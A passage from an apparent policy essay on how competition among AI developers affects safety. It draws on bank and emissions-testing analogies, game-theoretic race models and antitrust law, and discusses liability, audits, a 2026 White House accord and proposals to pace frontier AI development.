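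Both arguments can be right, because competition makes a bank's own position less valuable and also lowers the loan rates that tempt borrowers to gamble. Boyd and De Nicoló's work is theoretical, so it shows that Keeley's result need not hold everywhere, but it doesn't show that the result was wrong for American banks.

Companies that build products on AI models resemble a bank's borrowers. If a developer charges them high prices, they may spend less on testing or use a cheaper model with weaker safeguards. Competition that lowers developers' prices could therefore make the final products safer. But a bank loses money when its borrowers fail, whereas a developer may lose little when a customer's badly tested product harms a third party. Capital rules also limit how much risk banks can take, and AI developers have no equivalent.

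### Emissions tests and lenient inspectors

Competition can also weaken safety checks. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Car owners wanted their cars to pass, while most of the harm from dirty exhaust fell on other people. The state limited the price of a test, so garages could do little to attract customers by charging less.

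Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors nearby had considerably higher pass rates. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Together, these findings are strong evidence that competition encouraged leniency, although the study compared pass rates statistically and did not catch individual garages cheating.

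Emissions testing is a closer comparison to AI than airlines or banks are when customers want something that harms others. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will look for a host with no filters, just as the owner of a polluting car looks for a lenient garage. The comparison fits ordinary business customers less well, because a model's mistakes cost them money. AI hosts can also compete on price, so they depend less than garages do on leniency to attract customers.

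The study may be most relevant to the outside organisations that examine AI models. If developers choose and pay their own examiners, an examiner that reports serious problems could lose work to a more forgiving one. To reduce this risk, Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. Those reviewers must publish their findings and remain free to criticise Anthropic, except where doing so would reveal confidential information. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the examiner would be a stronger protection.

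## Rules and agreements that change the incentives

A developer that leaves out a safeguard saves money and may release its model sooner, while others bear much of any resulting damage. Liability makes the developer pay for more of that damage. A minimum standard removes the cost advantage, because rivals have to pay for the same safeguard, and a limit on speed removes the head start. The table compares these measures with three others.

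| Measure | What changes for a developer | Likely effect on prices and access | Reach over open-weight developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | It pays for more of the damage it causes | Adds expected damages to prices and may keep risky models off the market | Weak, unless they have local assets |
| Minimum safety standards | It can't undercut rivals by leaving out a safeguard | Adds a fixed cost that weighs most on small developers | Can bind local hosts and business users, but not private copies |
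| Disclosure and audits | It has more to lose from a hidden flaw | Small cost, and customers can compare models | Outsiders can test published weights, but not inspect training |
| Limits on speed | It can't get ahead by hurrying | Delays better models, but leaves more computing for customers | None without an international agreement |
| Fewer competitors | It has fewer rivals for the prize and more to protect | Higher prices and fewer alternatives | None |
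| Public development | The public developer needn't earn back its training costs | Cheap access, paid for by taxpayers | None, but gives their users an alternative |

### Liability and minimum standards

Even well-designed liability rules don't stop firms from rushing to release first. Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the advantage of being first and making products less alike, but admit governments have few tools for either. They conclude that direct regulation based on risk may be necessary to prevent premature releases.

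Liability also deters less as the possible damage grows beyond what a developer can pay. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is $500 million, but the developer's is at most $20 million, so it would refuse to spend $30 million on a safeguard that eliminated the risk. Victims would also have to prove whose model an attacker had used, which is hard if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.

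A tax on risky releases has a different weakness. Choi and colleagues describe work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who find that such a tax falls short because regulators can't see what developers believe about the dangers of their own models. They propose separate rules for experiments and for public release.

A minimum standard applies before anyone is harmed, and helps most if the main danger comes from the least careful developer. However, it costs developers more per token if they sell fewer tokens. If every developer had to spend $10 million on testing a model, one that sold 50 trillion tokens would need an extra 20 cents per million tokens to cover the cost, while one that sold 5 trillion would need an extra $2. Exempting small developers would spare them this cost, but they can also build dangerous models.

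The EU's AI Act makes safety testing and incident reporting mandatory for the most powerful models, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. In the United States, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework in June 2026, and leading developers agreed in August to let the government review their frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework or its thresholds, according to Fortune (2026). A small developer that wasn't involved may therefore not know whether its next model is covered. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, argues that Trump has in effect created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

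### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Nvidia, xAI, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Developers monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
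- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties, but it does not rule out later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". None of the leading Chinese open-weight developers signed, although every company that did, except Anthropic, has published the weights of some models.

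Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer can still choose how much computing to use for capability research. An audit doesn't change the value of a month's head start, so the threshold for accepting one more month of delay stays at 8.3 percent. Audits might lead developers to do more safety work, but faster racing would offset part of the benefit. If safety received 25 percent of computing, the probability of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent, or 4.1 percent if a common rule also limited speed.

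That is a strong case for adding a speed limit, but not for dismissing audits. A fall from 75 to 53.6 percent would be a major improvement, if audits could increase safety work that much. Gan's model also leaves out how well monitoring works. In practice, an auditor might discover that a safeguard has stopped working, and published findings would help customers choose a safer product, though the accord doesn't require companies to publish any.

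### Calls to slow down

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, called on the whole industry to develop new capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

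On November 30, in the second part of the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

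Gan's model helps explain why one company's restraint achieves so little. In the table's starting case, three developers each put 50 percent of their computing into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. One developer then cuts its share, and its two rivals respond.

| Share kept by one developer | Rivals' new share | Catastrophe probability | Probability if all three cut to the same share |
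|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a developer that almost stops its research achieves only 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of that effect comes from the developer's own restraint. If the rivals hadn't responded, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so their slowdown lowered it by only about four more percentage points.

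If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals may not change their pace. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a month's head start also changes their odds of winning by more, which is a reason to speed up. With three developers, the two effects cancel out when the prize is three times what a developer is worth without it, which is Gan's main assumption. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

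A common rule could work without almost completely stopping research. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months would lower the probability from 75 to 47 percent. But a voluntary promise by all three wouldn't hold in the model, because each would gain by breaking it.

### When two firms hold back without a law

In Gan's model, each developer chooses its research share only once. Firms have more reason to cooperate when they can watch each other and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two such firms would hold back.

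Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1, and "pacing" means advancing at exactly that speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the level of safety. If either firm's capabilities exceed that level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

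A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest case, the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far a firm is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets by racing, whatever its rival does.

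Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace. The cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent.

- **Risk below 5 percent a year:** Racing persists. Pacing can't last, because either firm would earn more by racing.
- **Risk between 5 and 10 percent:** Either outcome is possible. Both firms would earn more if they paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
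- **Risk above 10 percent:** Constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead gains by holding back for a while even if its rival races on. Pacing is stable.

The firms count only their own lost profits. In this example, a 4 percent yearly risk of disaster wouldn't stop them from racing, even if the disaster would also kill many people.

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 2.5 and 5 percent. In Gan's model, better safety research made developers race faster. In this model, it lets firms that are pacing move faster without danger, so they give up less by holding back. Public money for safety research could therefore help sustain an agreement, though without one it might speed up a race.

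Restraint is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. In another version of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a new system, after a fixed lag, so it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example above, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year and a yearly risk of 5.5 percent, the formula implies that pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than about a year. If every rate were five times as high, which may be closer to the speed of the AI market, the limit would be about eleven weeks. At the original rates and a risk of 7 percent, pacing could survive a lag of more than four years, so secrecy matters most when the risk is barely high enough to justify restraint. But once capabilities are hidden, racing is also a possible outcome at any level of risk.

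Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, could track progress before deployment. Such audits could slow a race more directly than anything in Gan's discussion of the accord, but only if rivals learned the results. Sharing the results could also speed up the race, because in the older race models, rivals who discover they are level may hurry.

### The competition-law problem

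When competing developers agree to slow down, they also agree to give customers less. Suppose the next generation of models would cut the price of a job from $80 to $60, and customers run a million such jobs a month. If the leading developers agree to wait three months, customers pay $60 million more than they otherwise would, whatever the companies' motives. Meetings about safety also give rivals a chance to discuss prices, or to write standards that newcomers can't afford to meet.

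Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made a similar complaint in a lawsuit filed in California on September 18, 2026. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

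Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements by Amodei, who wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman, who said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. These statements show the companies knew of the legal problem, but public support for an essay is weaker evidence of a deal than a signed commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models ten days after the essay, so any slowdown hadn't yet reached their products.

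American courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, but judge many other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies this rule to qualifying joint research and standard-setting. Companies that develop a shared test for dangerous capabilities therefore have a reasonable defence. An agreement to delay products is harder to defend. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

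AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, considers whether existing law is enough or agencies should give clearer guidance.

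The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) describes a letter from a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general who object to leaving safety to the companies. They want federal oversight of safety tests, public findings after incidents, international cooperation to pace AI, and critical safety decisions made by people "unburdened by profit maximization." The announcement takes no position on an antitrust exemption, but the group opposes any federal law that would override state laws. This could matter because states have their own antitrust laws, and a federal exemption that left those in force would only partly protect the companies.

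EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. A shared safety test could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a joint delay would be harder to justify, especially if most of the benefit went to people who don't use the products. Authorities have given companies little guidance. Choi and colleagues note that competition agencies in Britain, France, Portugal and Japan have published reports on AI models, but that none has systematically examined how competition affects safety.

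A legal limit on the pace of research avoids much of this problem, because companies can follow the law without making a deal with their rivals. It also binds companies that would refuse to join such a deal. If lawmakers prefer an exemption, they could limit it to agreements on testing, incidents and the pace of research, let new developers join on equal terms, and have officials attend the talks. Gan supports treating such agreements differently from deals on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The two kinds of agreement are hard to separate, since slower research also means fewer new products.

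### Fewer competitors or a public developer

In Gan's scenario, going from three racing developers to two lowers the probability of catastrophe to 53 percent. A rule that delays all three by at most a year lowers it to 47 percent and preserves more price competition. Reducing the number of developers therefore looks like a poor choice if governments can enforce the delay. Having fewer developers also wouldn't remove open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

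A public developer would have less commercial reason to race, but private developers would keep theirs, and a government that feared falling behind another country might also hurry. Access is a stronger reason for public development. The developer in the first section's example had to charge $3 per million tokens, including $2 for training. If the public paid the $100 million training cost, the developer could charge $1. Publishing the weights would also reduce the dependence on Chinese models that worried the House committees, but, as with other open-weight models, a dangerous one would be hard to recall.

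### Should open-weight developers be exempt?

Some duties, such as monitoring use or withdrawing a faulty model, make little sense for a developer that cannot control other people's copies. If courts held it liable for everything users did with those copies, it would probably stop publishing. Customers would then lose a cheap alternative, and researchers would lose models they can inspect.

Some duties, such as testing before release, matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because release is the developer's last chance to keep a dangerous model away from attackers. Exempting open-weight models from every duty would also reward developers for publishing a model that couldn't pass the tests for a closed one. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls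 a systemic risk.

Lawmakers could sensibly excuse open-weight developers from duties they can't carry out and keep paperwork light for weak models, but still require tests before the release of any model that might be dangerous.

No single country can enforce such a rule everywhere. A developer in China can publish weights that an American downloads within hours. American regulators could still require hosts and cloud companies to run only models that have passed certain tests. This would cover much of the American use of a model as large as Kimi K3, since few people own the eight-chip machine it needs. It wouldn't cover users in other countries or small models that run on a laptop. It would also cover less over time as cheaper hardware lets more people run strong models privately.
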